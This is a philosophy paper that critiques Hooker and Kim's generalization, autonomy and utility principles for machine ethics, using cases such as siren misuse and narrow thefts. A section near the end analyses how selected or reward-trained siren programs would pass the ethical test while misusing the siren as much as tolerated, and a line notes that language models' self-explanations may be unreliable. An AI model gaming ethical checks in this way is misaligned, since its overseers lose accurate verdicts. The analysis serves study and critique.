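In Berker's other case, an eye doctor treats a minor infection with drops that will cause severe kidney failure because the patient has a rare gene. The doctor knows this but would have given the same drops to a patient without the gene. The kidney failure plays no part in the doctor's reasons, so even the most general true statement of those reasons leaves it out. Berker objects that a moral test should take exactly this kind of fact into account. Hooker and Kim can accept this as a limit of the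 generalization principle, since their separate principle of autonomy covers serious injury.

### Two readings of "the agent's reasons"

The day care question is ambiguous. It could mean whether the driver would in fact use the siren when late for day care, or whether the driver would regard being late as a good enough reason to use it. On the first, behavioural reading, an agent's reasons are the conditions under which the agent would act, while on the second, justificatory reading, they are the conditions that the agent takes to justify acting.

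Hooker and Kim define reasons in terms of justification, and later versions strengthen the definition. Kim and colleagues describe reasons as considerations that the agent consciously uses to justify a choice, and the watch thief in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* consciously cites his reasons. But the evidence in the ambulance case is largely behavioural. We conclude that the boss was not essential to the driver's reason because the driver would have used the siren for the day care trip too. Justification becomes relevant again with Hooker and Kim's proviso that the driver has "no particular reason" to treat the two trips differently. The proviso does not settle what to conclude about a driver who would treat them differently but could not say why.

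Behavioural evidence would be easier to defend if an agent's principles were laws of that agent's conduct. Mandle, in *Maxims*, interprets Kant as holding that maxims are causal laws that explain a person's actions and apply only to that person. Such a law would cover trips the driver has not yet made. Mandle adds that his interpretation explains why we have only limited access to our maxims. Hooker and Kim cannot simply adopt this interpretation, because they distinguish an agent's reasons from the causes of the agent's behaviour.

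People mostly do what they think they have good reason to do, so the two readings usually agree. Habit is one exception. A driver who has spent twenty years answering emergency calls may switch on the siren without thinking whenever traffic slows. On the behavioural reading, this driver has a very general plan. On the justificatory reading, there is no plan to test, because the driver does not think that slow traffic justifies the siren and would turn it off if they noticed it. Hooker and Kim say that a man who avoids a bridge without giving any reason is not acting at all, and they would probably say the same of the driver, even though other motorists still have to pull over.

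Weakness of will can reverse the verdict. Suppose a driver thinks that any important engagement justifies using the siren, but would use it only for the trip to the boss because they are too timid to use it near the day care centre, where other parents would see. The behavioural reading then yields the narrow plan, which passes, while the justificatory reading yields the general plan, which fails. It would be odd if timidity about day care made the trip to the boss ethical, so the justificatory reading seems better. However, it fits badly with Hooker and Kim's requirement that the conditions be jointly sufficient, because the timid driver may never have decided to act whenever those conditions hold.

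A trained machine may behave in a certain way without having reasons for it. If a neural network controls an ambulance's siren, engineers can run it on thousands of imaginary trips and record when the siren comes on. But unless someone has built the system to produce reasons, it has none for using the siren. Hooker and Kim suggest in their 2019 AI Magazine article that the plan might then be to turn the siren on if a network with a certain architecture and training indicates that it should be on. The designer would have to investigate what would happen if every ambulance followed the network, which Hooker and Kim admit could be difficult because the network is not transparent.

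This plan seems to violate their own maximality rule. The designer presumably chose the network because it gets patients to hospital quickly, and would have accepted another that was just as fast. In that case the designer's real reason is speed, and the architecture is as incidental as the fact that the thief's item is a watch.

### Where generalizing stops

The watch thief's plan refers to "an item on display" and not to a watch, but the shop may not matter to him either. If he would also take an unlocked bicycle or a coat from a restaurant, his plan is to take anything he wants and can get away with taking. We could generalize further, to principles as broad as Berker's example, "I will do what it takes to get what I want".

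If we generalize too far, the test stops working. Berker considers a plan to say something to someone in order to suit one's own purpose. Everyone could act on this plan, so it presumably passes, but making a lying promise is one way of carrying it out.

Testing very general plans can also rule out acts that are not wrong. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, imagines an egoist who acts on the maxim "do whatever is best for me". He pays his debts to protect his reputation and saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. Parfit says that these acts have no moral worth but are not wrong. If the egoist's maxim fails the test because it would also lead him to steal, then the test rules out saving the child too.

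Several Kantians have tried to determine how general a maxim should be. According to Berker, O'Neill first identified the maxim with the agent's specific intention, and later with an underlying principle that controls such intentions. Herman applies Kant's test to "generic" maxims, the most general ones of their kind. Kant's examples range from avoiding deadly silences at a dinner party to the Categorical Imperative, so they do not settle the matter. Kahn, in *Individual Maxim Tokens not Abstract Maxim Types*, notes that philosophers still debate how general a principle must be to count as a maxim.

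Hooker and Kim generalize a plan only as far as it remains true of the agent, so they need no fixed level of generality, and different agents can stop at different points. The sufficiency requirement shows where the limit is. A thief who would not steal from a friend needs a condition about whom he steals from. "I want it and can get it" is too broad for anyone who would refuse to kill for a watch. The ambulance plan needs the words "really important" because without them it would commit the driver to using the siren on the way to the cinema.

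This does not help with Parfit's egoist, because his very broad principle really is true of him. The 2018 rule partly answers this case because it compares only plans with the same action A. If the action is saving a child, the egoist's plan is to save a child whenever that is best for him, and everyone could do the same without removing his reason. If the action is stealing, his plan is to steal whenever that is best for him, and it fails because shops would lock up their goods.

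But the watch example generalizes the action as well as the conditions, from stealing a watch to stealing an item. If that is allowed, it is unclear why we should stop before reaching "do whatever is best for me". Otherwise, somebody has to choose how to describe the action, which brings back part of the description problem.

Kirschbaum argues in *How to Solve the Problem of False Positives Abductively* that we can know only the most universal maxim. On this account, a maxim explains why an agent has a reason to act. We can know such explanations only by inference to the best explanation, and more universal explanations are better. The most universal maxim cannot include details about watches or bosses, and it is the same for everyone: if an action is the sole means to maximize an agent's end, the agent has a reason to perform it.

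Kirschbaum bases maximality on how we explain actions, whereas Hooker and Kim want a true account of the driver's reasons. However, a broader explanation is better only if it is still accurate. "The driver uses the siren to get anywhere at all" is broader than "The driver uses the siren when it is really important to be on time", but it wrongly implies that the driver would use the siren on the way to the cinema. The thief and the egoist who saves the child could also both be acting on Kirschbaum's principle, so testing that principle alone cannot distinguish them.

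### When two reasons would each be enough

An agent may also have more than one most general plan. Berker points out that descriptions of an act do not form a single scale from specific to general. If someone downloads a pirated album, the act can be described as "downloading this album from any server" or "downloading any album from this server." These descriptions are about equally general, but neither includes the other. Hooker and Kim's rule eliminates a plan only if the agent has a strictly broader one, so several plans can remain.

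Stating reasons in their most general form matters when an agent has two reasons that would each be enough. Suppose a driver has a dying patient aboard and a boss waiting at the hospital, and would have used the siren for either one alone. The driver then has two maximal plans, one for patients in urgent need and one for important appointments. The patient plan passes the generalization test, but the appointment plan fails. Deletion cannot reveal which plan the driver acted on, because the driver would still have used the siren if either reason were removed. The deletion test that Berker criticizes would therefore strike out both reasons.

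We could try to combine the plans: "Use the siren if a patient urgently needs a hospital, or if I have an important appointment and can get away with it." This is more general than either plan, so it would replace them both. If everyone adopted it and the city cracked down on drivers going to appointments, some patients would still urgently need a hospital, so the combined condition could still hold and the driver could still use the siren. The combined plan would therefore pass the test, even though it tells the driver to use the siren to get to an appointment on days with no patient.

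Hooker and Kim exclude this combination because they state their rule only for conjunctions, which are conditions linked by "and". But someone could easily avoid this restriction by introducing a single term, such as "a worthwhile trip", that covers both patients and appointments.

If we test the two plans separately, the driver should clearly keep the patient plan and give up the appointment plan. But the maximality rule does not settle whether the trip with the patient was ethical. If every plan behind an action has to pass, the driver did wrong by rushing a dying patient to hospital. More plausibly, one passing plan is enough, but then an action can be ethical even though the agent also had a sufficient reason that fails the test. Berker sets such cases aside by assuming that each action has a single maxim, while acknowledging that people can clearly act for several reasons.

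### From a rule to an assumption

Over time, Hooker and his co-authors have said less about maximality. The 2018 paper contains the formal rule, the day care question and an explanation of why the test needs both. In their 2019 AI Magazine article, Hooker and Kim say that the "if" part of a machine's rule must capture the true reason "in full generality", and they apply this to ambulance software that splits one general instruction into many specific ones.

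In 2021, Kim and colleagues covered the requirement in a single sentence, which asks for the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the action. Their siren plan was already general, so they did not ask what the driver would do on another day. In a 2024 position paper in Nerode and Liu's proceedings, Hooker only assumed generality.

The 2024 arrow also supports the behavioural reading, because it describes only what the agent will do. On that reading, the timid driver, who would use the siren only for the boss, would have the narrow plan and pass the test.

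Hooker and Kim assign the task of finding the most general plan to humans. They also treat the human programmer as the agent, so the person who identifies the plan may be the same person whose reasons it states and who would benefit from stating it narrowly. By 2019, they expected that a truly autonomous machine would itself check the overarching plans behind its more specific ones.

Hooker and Kim say that their approach calls on human judgment "only in matters of fact". What the driver would do when late for day care is a matter of fact, though it may be hard to discover. But the trips to the boss and to day care both fit more than one general reason, such as "it is really important to be on time" and "someone is waiting for me". Asking about a trip to catch a flight would help separate these two, but other candidates would remain, and the person looking for the plan has to think of them.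 Hooker and Kim hope a machine will be able to explain an action by citing the maximal plan behind the rule it followed. If the programmer has picked the wrong general reason, the machine's explanation will also be wrong.

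## Whether the test stops self-serving reasons

The thief in the yellow raincoat made his theft look harmless by describing it narrowly. In *Doing Ethics with Our Brains*, Hooker remarks that humans are very talented at rationalizing, and that even terrorists justify what they do. He proposes agreeing on a few principles before looking at any particular issue, and sticking to them even when we dislike the outcome. This stops people from picking whichever principle suits them. But someone who accepts the generalization principle can still give a convenient account of their own reasons, so Hooker and his co-authors also need the rule that only the agent's real reasons count.

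### The argument from real reasons

The argument that redescription cannot help an agent is spread over several of their papers. Put together, it has five steps:

1. An agent acts for reasons, which are the conditions that it takes as justifying the action.
2. Which conditions these are is a fact about the agent, and describing the action in other words does not change it.
3. The agent's action plan contains those conditions and no others, in the most general form that is true of its reasoning.
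4. If the conditions justify the action for this agent, they justify it for anyone who meets them.
5. The action passes only if the agent can rationally believe that the conditions would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way.

It follows that an agent whose plan fails cannot rescue it with a better description. The agent would have to act for different reasons.

The test consists of steps 4 and 5. A liar who grants everyone the same excuse but counts on them not to use it accepts step 4 but not step 5. Forschler, in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, finds the same gap in Kant. According to Forschler, Kant's own aims require only step 4, and the Formula of Universal Law is a quite different requirement.

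Steps 2 and 3 are supposed to stop redescription, and they would matter for any test that examines reasons. They leave open whether anyone can find out what the agent's reasons are, and whether an agent could pass by actually having narrower reasons instead of just claiming to have them.

### Padded rationales

Hooker's example in *Doing Ethics with Our Brains* is a student who cheats on an exam because he can get away with it, wants a good job and expects the grade to help him get one. If everyone with these reasons cheated, either grades would become meaningless or the school would crack down. Now suppose the student has heard of the generalization test and says he plans to cheat in maritime law exams held during a thunderstorm in a room with a broken clock. Hardly anyone will be in that position, so the school would not notice if everyone adopted the plan.

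The student's rationale is padded with conditions that played no part in his decision. He would also have cheated in sunshine and with a working clock, so neither the weather nor the clock condition is individually necessary. He would have cheated in tax law too, so maximality widens "maritime law" to any exam that affects his grade. These changes leave his original plan, which fails the test.

*O'Neill and Kant on Rational Willing* (Banham, 2012) discusses a 1985 essay by O'Neill that suggests another reply to what Banham calls "maxim-fiddling". Critics worry that any act can pass the test under some description because they treat the test as a way to grade outward acts. On O'Neill's reading, we should mainly use it to test our own aims. A student who honestly wants to know whether his aim is acceptable gains nothing by mentioning the thunderstorm.

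This reply is less reassuring when one party examines another. A company that sells ambulance software profits if a regulator approves it, and a regulator who believes a padded rationale will reach the wrong verdict. The principle is not at fault, just as a false tax return does not reveal a loophole in the tax law, but it protects the public only if the regulator can compare the company's statement with what the software would do in other situations.

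### Agents who misjudge their own reasons

The student knows that the thunderstorm is irrelevant, but other people sincerely believe that the irrelevant details they add to their reasons matter. For example, a driver might think she uses the siren only because meetings with her boss are vital to the ambulance service, when in fact she would use it for any engagement that mattered to her.

Kant admits in the *Groundwork* that nobody can rule out this kind of mistake. He says experience cannot establish with complete certainty even one case in which a person acted purely from duty. Someone may examine themselves as strictly as possible and find no motive except duty strong enough to explain a good deed. A hidden impulse of self-love could still have been the real cause, because we like to flatter ourselves with nobler motives than we have. Kant is discussing moral worth, but the same uncertainty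 affects any test that starts from the agent's maxim.

People can be confidently wrong about why they made even a trivial choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a study in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When interviewers asked why, none of them mentioned position, and virtually all denied that it could have had any effect.

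In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. On three of these trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in about 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than about a quarter even when later reports of suspicion were included. Some who noticed nothing justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

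Hooker and Kim could reconcile the stockings experiment with their view if the position of a pair made its knit look finer and the shopper chose it for the finer knit. The position would then be a psychological cause and the knit would be a reason, even though the shopper was wrong about the knit. The earrings are harder to explain this way, because the face the person had picked had no earrings, so they cannot have been a reason for picking it. Both experiments concern choices with little at stake, and people may know more about why they commit a crime, but a sincere and fluent explanation can still be wrong.

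Kim and colleagues cite research on "motivated blindness", in which people fail to notice unethical behaviour when noticing it would be against their financial interest. This research also counts against relying on programmers to state the reasons behind a product they hope to sell.

Self-deception doesn't defeat the test if somebody else understands the agent's reasons better than she does. Hooker observes that we spend a lifetime learning to guess why people do what they do, and that we need this skill to judge whether their conduct is ethical. Banham similarly thinks we infer a person's maxims by connecting their actions with each other. A colleague who has seen the siren log, with its trips to the dentist and the day care centre, may understand the driver's plan better than she does. Without a log, somebody has to ask her what she would do when late for day care, and her answer may be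 as self-serving as her original explanation. The same difficulty arises when language models explain their own answers.

Hooker's definition of reasons also lets people pass the test by deceiving themselves. It counts only what the agent "consciously takes to justify the action", which excludes the driver's hidden motive. Her conscious rationale mentions only the boss, so the narrow plan really is her plan, and it passes. Hooker could avoid this result by counting hidden motives as reasons, as Kant's worry about self-love suggests, but he would then have to give up the requirement that reasons be conscious.

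### Sincerely narrow rationales

Now suppose the driver is neither lying nor mistaken. She uses the siren only when heavy traffic makes her late to meet her boss, and she considers no other private engagement important enough. The siren log supports this. Maximality cannot justify attributing a broader plan to her, because she does not act on one.

Hooker and Kim themselves call this narrow rule generalizable, because its circumstances rarely occur. They assumed it was not the driver's real plan. This driver really does plan to follow the rule, so her misuse of the ambulance passes the test.

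Parfit raised the same problem for Kant, and philosophers call it the rarity objection. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010), a blog post, quotes the example from his book *On What Matters*. Parfit imagines stealing a wallet from a woman in a white dress who is eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. His maxim is to do exactly this whenever he can. He could rationally will that everyone act on it, because anyone else is very unlikely ever to have the opportunity. For the same reason, he can rationally believe that he would still get away with it if everyone had his plan, so he passes Hooker and Kim's test too.

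An ordinary thief who used this description would be adding details that aren't among his actual reasons, and Hooker and Kim could reject his rationale on that ground. Parfit rules out this reply by supposing that the thief is "a whimsical kleptomaniac" who really does act on the maxim.

### Replies to the rarity objection

One Kantian reply to Parfit draws on O'Neill's account of maxims, which suggests that the kleptomaniac has misidentified his own. As Banham explains it, a maxim is an underlying aim, and the policy involving strawberries is only a specific way of serving it. If the kleptomaniac's aim is to amuse himself by taking other people's things, we should test that aim. This reply works when the agent has such an aim, but it then gives the same result as maximality. If no other theft would amuse the kleptomaniac, he doesn't have the broader aim.

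Others say that a rule about strawberries cannot be a maxim because maxims are general by definition. Hoesch and Sticker (2021), in *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, reply that very general maxims also cause trouble. They consider the maxim "Keep your promises to friends!" If it has no exceptions, a person with little money might have to keep a promise to lend it to a friend for luxuries and leave a needy creditor unpaid. Nobody could rationally will that as a law for everyone, since they might one day be the creditor. If the maxim has unstated exceptions, it gives no guidance when two obligations conflict. Requiring maxims to be very general would therefore leave hardly any that both pass the test and guide action.

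In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) offers a different way to exclude strange maxims. She discusses Paul Dietrichson's example of a mother whose maxim is to kill any baby she has that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard says this isn't a properly formulated maxim, because a baby's weight is not by itself recognizable as a reason for killing it. The formula tests whether reasons are sufficient, so a maxim has to include a reason. She substitutes a maxim that is just as horrible but does include one, which is to get enough sleep by killing children who cry more than average at night.

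A white dress is not a recognizable reason for theft either, so Korsgaard could reject the kleptomaniac's maxim as badly formed. Hooker and Kim can't easily do the same, because they allow an agent's reasons to be bad ones. Her requirement also would not rule out the ambulance driver's reason, since being late for the boss is a recognizable reason to hurry.

Korsgaard also says that the test is meant to forbid actions that achieve their purposes only because they are exceptional. A lying promise works because other people are honest. The narrow driver benefits in the same way, since her siren clears the road because hundreds of other drivers who are late for something leave theirs off. But Hooker and Kim's formula generalizes her action only to people *with her reasons*. Most of the drivers whose restraint she relies on are in a hurry for different reasons, so the formula leaves them out.

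Korsgaard tests a maxim by imagining that the action has become the standard way of achieving the agent's purpose. If the driver's purpose is to be on time, she fails the test, because using the siren would be the standard way for every ambulance driver to be on time. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, builds on this interpretation and leaves circumstances out of maxims, so a maxim states only an action and a purpose. Olson explains in a footnote that including circumstances would let people tailor their maxims to get the verdict they want. But people can still tailor the purpose. The driver can say, for example, that her purpose is to be on time for her boss. Fixing the vocabulary of maxims in advance would be a more thorough remedy.

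Parfit (2017) compares giving up maxims in the sense of policies, as he wanted Kantians to do, to throwing a ship's cargo overboard to save the people on it. Barbara Herman replies with an example, which Hoesch and Sticker report, of a gangster who undergoes a moral conversion and regrets the person he was, including things he never did but easily could have done. She uses him to show what ethics loses if it considers only actions. The example is a good argument for keeping policies, but it doesn't help against policies that rarely apply. A driver whose policy is sincerely narrow would have misused the siren in very few other situations, so she has less to regret than an ordinary selfish driver.

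Parfit's own solution is to test the morally relevant description of an act instead of the agent's maxim. The strawberries are then irrelevant, but it may matter that the thief is stealing, merely for amusement, from someone no richer than himself. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* objects that we would then need another moral theory to determine which facts are relevant, so Kant's formula would no longer be the fundamental principle. Hoesch and Sticker try to avoid this problem by pointing out that we can have reasons to prefer one state of affairs to another before we know what our duties are. A fact is morally relevant if it affects those reasons. How badly off a person is can affect whether we have reason to want her to receive a benefit, but her sex and skin colour do not.

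Hoesch and Sticker combine this with the idea that an act is permissible if at least one permissible maxim would allow it. A maxim may leave out some relevant facts but may not include irrelevant ones. The kleptomaniac's maxim is therefore inadmissible even though he sincerely holds it. Hooker and Kim could adopt the same restriction, but somebody would then have to judge which facts are morally relevant, and they hoped to need human judgment only for matters of fact. On Hoesch and Sticker's view, an act can also be permissible when the agent's own maxim is not, so the agent's actual reasons would no longer determine whether the act is permissible.

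### Having no reason for the difference

Hooker and Kim could also appeal to their proviso about day care, that a driver with no particular reason to treat the two trips differently must really have more general reasons.

This is sensible as advice on weighing evidence. People who treat two similar trips differently can usually say why, so a driver who claims to do so but can't explain it is probably padding her stated reason. If she can explain it, her explanation gives us something more general to test. Suppose she says that her boss can fire her and the day care centre can't. Her plan is then to use the siren whenever her job is at stake, which covers many more trips. Or she may say that she limits herself to the boss because the city would notice if she did it more often. Her plan is then to use the siren for her own purposes as often as she safely can. If every driver did that, the combined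 misuse could provoke a crackdown, and her plan would fail.

The reply doesn't help with a driver who really does treat the trips differently without a reason, because her behaviour refutes the inference that her plan is more general. Hooker and Kim could instead insist that a rational agent *must* have a reason for treating similar cases differently. That would be a new requirement, because the universality of reason concerns different people with the same reasons, not one person on different days. It would also be easy to satisfy, since the kleptomaniac can truthfully say that white dresses delight him and blue ones don't.

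### Splitting one rule into many

One driver who occasionally misuses the siren may do little harm, but the effects of many narrow rules can add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a city tolerates siren abuse on up to 100 trips a day and cracks down if there is more. If all drivers adopted the general plan of using the siren whenever it is important to be on time and they can get away with it, they would abuse it on 2,000 trips a day. These trips can be divided into 400 kinds by the local cause of the delay, such as a drawbridge near one depot or a level crossing near another. Each kind has its own narrow rule, which applies to five trips a day.

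| What all drivers adopt | Abuses per day | The city's response |
|---|---|---|
| The general plan | 2,000 | Cracks down |
| One narrow rule | 5 | Tolerates it |
| 20 narrow rules | 100 | Tolerates them |
| 21 narrow rules | 105 | Cracks down |
| All 400 narrow rules | 2,000 | Cracks down |

Each narrow rule passes when we test it alone, because the number of trips rule *i* covers, nᵢ, is no more than the number the city tolerates, T. But the city will tolerate the abuse only if the total, n₁ + n₂ + … + n₄₀₀, is also no more than T. We could try to fix this by counting existing abuse, but then the first 20 rules would pass and the next would fail only because it came later.

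Maximality handles a driver who follows all 400 rules, because the general plan is then true of that driver and replaces them. A driver who follows only 30 unrelated rules is harder to handle. If everyone adopted those 30 rules, there would be 150 abuses a day and the city would crack down. But the general plan is false of this driver, who ignores the other 370 kinds of delay. The only broader plan that fits is a disjunctive one, a list joined by "or": use the siren if the drawbridge is up, or the level crossing is closed, and so on, provided that I can get away with it. This plan fails the test. Maximality would replace the 30 rules with it, but Hooker and Kim's 2018 definition excludes it by allowing only conditions joined by "and".

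They could drop that restriction, but it stops the driver with a dying patient and a waiting boss from combining an acceptable plan with an unacceptable one and passing the test with both.

No change to the definition would help if the rules belonged to different people. Suppose each of 400 depots follows only the rule that fits its own local delay. Maximality compares a plan only with other accounts of the same agent's reasoning, so it never merges the plans of two depots. To test the drawbridge rule, we imagine every driver in the city following it. Only the depot by the drawbridge has occasion to, so the siren is still abused just five times a day. Every depot passes the test this way, but together they abuse the siren 2,000 times a day, and the city cracks down on all of them.

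### What selection favours

Narrow rules like these can arise even when no one intends to evade the test. Suppose engineers have 1,000 candidate programs for controlling an ambulance siren, all of which save time by misusing it. Of these, 900 misuse it broadly but give a padded rationale, and 100 misuse it only under narrow conditions, which they state correctly. The engineers audit the candidates by simulating other trips, such as the one to day care, and each audit exposes 95 per cent of the false statements. The first audit leaves 45 padded candidates and the second leaves about two. All 100 narrow candidates pass both audits because their statements are true.

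A better audit therefore increases the share of sincerely narrow candidates among the survivors. But engineers who keep the fastest survivor may still pick one whose statement is false, because a padded candidate that passes the audit uses the siren on more trips and saves more time. Strengthening the audit shifts the advantage from lying to real narrowness, but at no strength does it favour a program that never misuses the siren, because that program passes every audit but is slower.

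Training a single program can have a similar effect. If the program loses reward whenever its plan fails the test, it could avoid the penalty by never misusing the siren, but it would then lose all the time that misuse saves. It would lose less time by adding a condition that actually limits when it uses the siren. The highest-scoring program that passes would probably misuse the siren on close to 100 trips a day, the most the city tolerates, choosing the trips where this saves the most time. If 20 operators in different parts of the city each trained a program this way, the total would again be about 2,000 trips a day.

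A defender of Hooker and Kim could reply by testing the engineers' own plan, which is to install the fastest siren rule that passes. If every operator's engineers did this, the city would crack down and the rules would stop saving time, so the plan fails the test. But it fails only if the engineers have reason to expect the crackdown. An engineer who knows about only one fleet and its 100 trips can rationally believe that the city will tolerate them.

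## Whether the autonomy and utility principles catch what slips through

An action plan that passes the generalization test must also respect the autonomy of other agents and do at least as much good as any other ethical option. So the kleptomaniac who robs only women in white dresses and the driver who misuses her siren only for her boss might still fail.

### Respect for autonomy

Kim and colleagues define respect for autonomy as not adopting an action plan that an agent is rationally required to believe is inconsistent with another agent's ethical action plan, unless the other agent has given informed consent. Murder, enslavement and serious injury are extreme violations because they interfere with so many plans.

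The argument again starts from the universality of reason. Someone who overrides another person's plans for certain reasons must accept that the other person could have the same reasons for overriding theirs. The first person would then be deciding not to do what they have decided to do, which is a contradiction. A critic who doubts that liars choose lying for everyone can doubt this step too, because accepting that another person might have an equally good reason is different from deciding to let that person override one's own plans.

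Agent a's plan C(a) ⇒ A(a) is consistent with agent b's plan C′(b) ⇒ A′(b) when the following is true, with ∨ meaning "or":

◇P( A(a) ∧ A′(b) ) ∨ ¬□P( C(a) ∧ C′(b) )

Agent a can rationally believe either that the two actions can occur together or that the two sets of reasons cannot both apply. If the reasons can never both apply, the actions never conflict.

Kim and colleagues apply this to a pedestrian, b, who steps into the street to catch a bus without noticing a car. Agent a pulls b back. Their plans are:

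- **Agent b:** If I want to catch a bus, the stop is across the street and no cars are coming, cross.
- **Agent a:** If b is about to cross and cars are coming, stop b.

Agent b cannot cross while a is preventing it, so the first half of the formula is false. But b's plan requires that no cars are coming and a's plan requires that some are, so the second half is true. Agent a has therefore used force without violating b's autonomy. In a companion case from 2018, Hooker and Kim suppose that no car is coming and a pulls b off the street anyway. Both sets of reasons apply in that case, so a does violate b's autonomy.

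These verdicts depend on both people's actual reasons. Suppose a is a prankster who grabs anyone stepping off the kerb, whether or not a car is coming. His plan conflicts with b's even when it happens to save b's life. Or suppose b is a daredevil who crosses regardless of traffic. A rescuer then interferes with b's actual plan, though the rescuer can rationally believe that b, like most pedestrians, would rather wait for the car to pass.

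That leniency lets an agent pad *someone else's* rationale. A care home that finds it convenient to lock its doors might assume that residents plan to go out only when the staff approve. If the home has no evidence to the contrary, it can rationally believe that the locked doors conflict with nobody's plan. It may therefore have more freedom if it never asks the residents about their plans.

Some violations have no identifiable victim. A person who throws a bomb into a crowd may not know whose plans it will destroy. Hooker and Kim's principle of joint autonomy covers this case by comparing the bomber's plan with the plans of the whole group, provided that those plans are consistent with each other. It does not help with the 400 depots that each misuse the siren five times a day, because the crackdown results from the combined plans of many depots and joint autonomy only combines the victims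 of a single plan. No depot has to believe that its own five trips will cause a crackdown. A siren also does not physically prevent other motorists from driving on.

### Consent in the medication case

Hooker and Kim also apply the autonomy principle to the Andersons' example of a patient who refuses to take a medicine on time. The Andersons assumed that notifying a supervisor would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree. The patient may prefer that the supervisor not know, but a preference is not an action plan, and the notification does not stop the patient from doing anything.

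To create a real conflict, they suppose that the patient will lose some privileges after the notification. The system may still notify the supervisor if the patient agreed to this rule on entering the institution. Consent then appears as a condition in the plans:

| Agent | Conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The patient consented and has not taken the medicine | Notify the supervisor |
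| A patient who took the medicine | The patient took the medicine and wants the privileges | Use the privileges |
| A patient who refused the medicine | The patient did not consent, has not taken the medicine and wants the privileges | Use the privileges |

The system's plan is consistent with both patients' plans because its conditions contradict the first patient's on whether the patient took the medicine, and the second's on whether the patient consented. If the system notified supervisors without asking for consent, its only condition would be that the patient missed the medicine, and its plan would conflict with the second patient's.

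But the plans in the table may not be the patients' real ones. A patient might agree to the rule, forget about it, and later plan to spend the evening in the garden. Consent plays no part in her reasoning. Hooker and Kim say that any *rational* plan of hers must include the condition that she has not consented, so they add it for her. Such a condition would be padding in the generalization test, because it played no part in the agent's reasoning, but here it makes the institution's conduct acceptable. They can reply that informed consent commits her whether or not she remembers it, but then the principle depends on her commitments and not just on the reasons she acts on.

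Hooker and Kim set a high standard for consent. The staff must make sure the patient understands the consequences, perhaps by discussing them instead of handing over "a sheaf of papers to sign". The patient must also have realistic alternatives to consenting.

### Plans that do not count

The autonomy principle protects only ethical plans, since Hooker and Kim do not count an unethical plan as an action plan. Stopping a bicycle thief therefore does not violate the thief's autonomy. Hooker adds that any force used must block only the unethical behaviour. We may grab a mugger's arm, but we may not tie up someone about to falsify a tax form, because that would also prevent many ethical actions.

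This exception could protect a thief whose narrow reasons are sincere. In their 2019 AI Magazine article, Hooker and Kim allow a robot to grab the arm of someone stealing a phone, on the ground that theft is "(normally) ungeneralizable". The kleptomaniac's theft, however, is generalizable, so stopping him would violate his autonomy unless another principle condemns the theft.

Hooker's principle of implied consent offers a solution. Under this principle, a householder may tie up a burglar if she must believe that the burglar would do the same in her place. Similarly, a kleptomaniac who would defend his own wallet has implicitly consented to others defending theirs. His victim may therefore resist, but the principle does not show that the theft is wrong.

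Kim and colleagues' definition of an unethical plan also has a logical problem. A plan is unethical if it fails the generalization or utility principle, or if it interferes with a plan that passes them, "and so on recursively". Suppose two plans pass both principles but each blocks the other. If the first is ethical, the second is unethical because it interferes with an ethical plan. We could equally well start with the second plan and conclude that the first is unethical, and the definition gives no way to choose between these answers.

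### Maximizing utility

Utilitarians usually judge an action by its consequences. Kim and colleagues instead ask what the agent can rationally believe about them. They argue that anyone who values something like happiness for its own sake must regard it as valuable for everybody. For given conditions, a plan to take action A meets their utility principle only if:

◇∀B( E(B) → u(A) ≥ u(B) )

Here u is an action's total expected utility for everyone affected. E(B) means that the alternative action B is available under the same conditions and that the plan to take it satisfies the other two principles. The agent must be able to rationally believe that no such alternative would have higher expected utility. A company therefore cannot justify sending an innocent manager to prison by the number of shareholders it would please, because that plan violates her autonomy and is excluded from the comparison.

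The utility principle can catch harms that the generalization test misses. When the narrow driver uses her siren, she arrives on time to meet her boss, but other motorists have to brake and swerve. Unless the meeting is very important, she cannot rationally believe that using the siren does the most good. Adding details to her rationale, such as a drawbridge, doesn't help, because they don't change how the siren affects traffic. The principle could also rule against each of the 400 depots separately, if each trip does more harm to motorists than good to the driver. But a depot that does not know about the others has no reason to count the risk of a crackdown.

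### Applying all three principles to a narrow theft

The kleptomaniac passes the generalization test because his opportunity is rare. His theft normally violates the utility principle, though, because the money his victim loses and the trouble he causes her outweigh his amusement.

The autonomy principle can condemn him too. Suppose the woman plans to buy a train ticket home with the money in her wallet. She cannot do that if he keeps the wallet, and his reasons for stealing it and hers for buying the ticket can all apply on the same afternoon. Both halves of the formula are therefore false, and he violates her autonomy. The rarity of white dresses and strawberries is irrelevant because the principle compares his plan with hers and does not depend on what would happen if everyone adopted his.

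Like the verdict on the watch theft, this result requires a strict reading of P. If physical possibility were enough, the theft would pass. The kleptomaniac might drop the wallet and the woman might find it before her train leaves, so the two actions would be possible together.

For the theft to violate her autonomy, the victim must also have a plan that it disrupts. Suppose the kleptomaniac takes a banknote that the woman left in an old coat years ago and will never miss. She would prefer to keep it, but she has no plan to use it, so he does not violate her autonomy. Hooker and Kim's list of typical violations includes coercion, injury, death and the suppression of rational faculties, but not theft. If he enjoys stealing the banknote and nobody suffers, the theft also does more good than leaving it alone, so it passes all three principles. Because the utility principle requires the best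 of the permitted actions, it would even be wrong for him not to steal the banknote.

Even the woman's plan to buy a ticket may lack protection, because Kim and colleagues exclude plans that fail the utility principle, and she could perhaps do more good by giving the money to charity and walking home. The same is true of most everyday plans. Kim and colleagues surely don't intend this, since they protect the pedestrian's plan without asking whether catching the bus maximizes happiness.

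Protecting plans that fail only on utility could repair the autonomy principle. It would also remove a circularity in the definitions. At present, a plan must respect autonomy to enter the utility comparison, but whether it respects autonomy can depend on whether other people's plans pass the utility principle.

### McDonald's counterexamples

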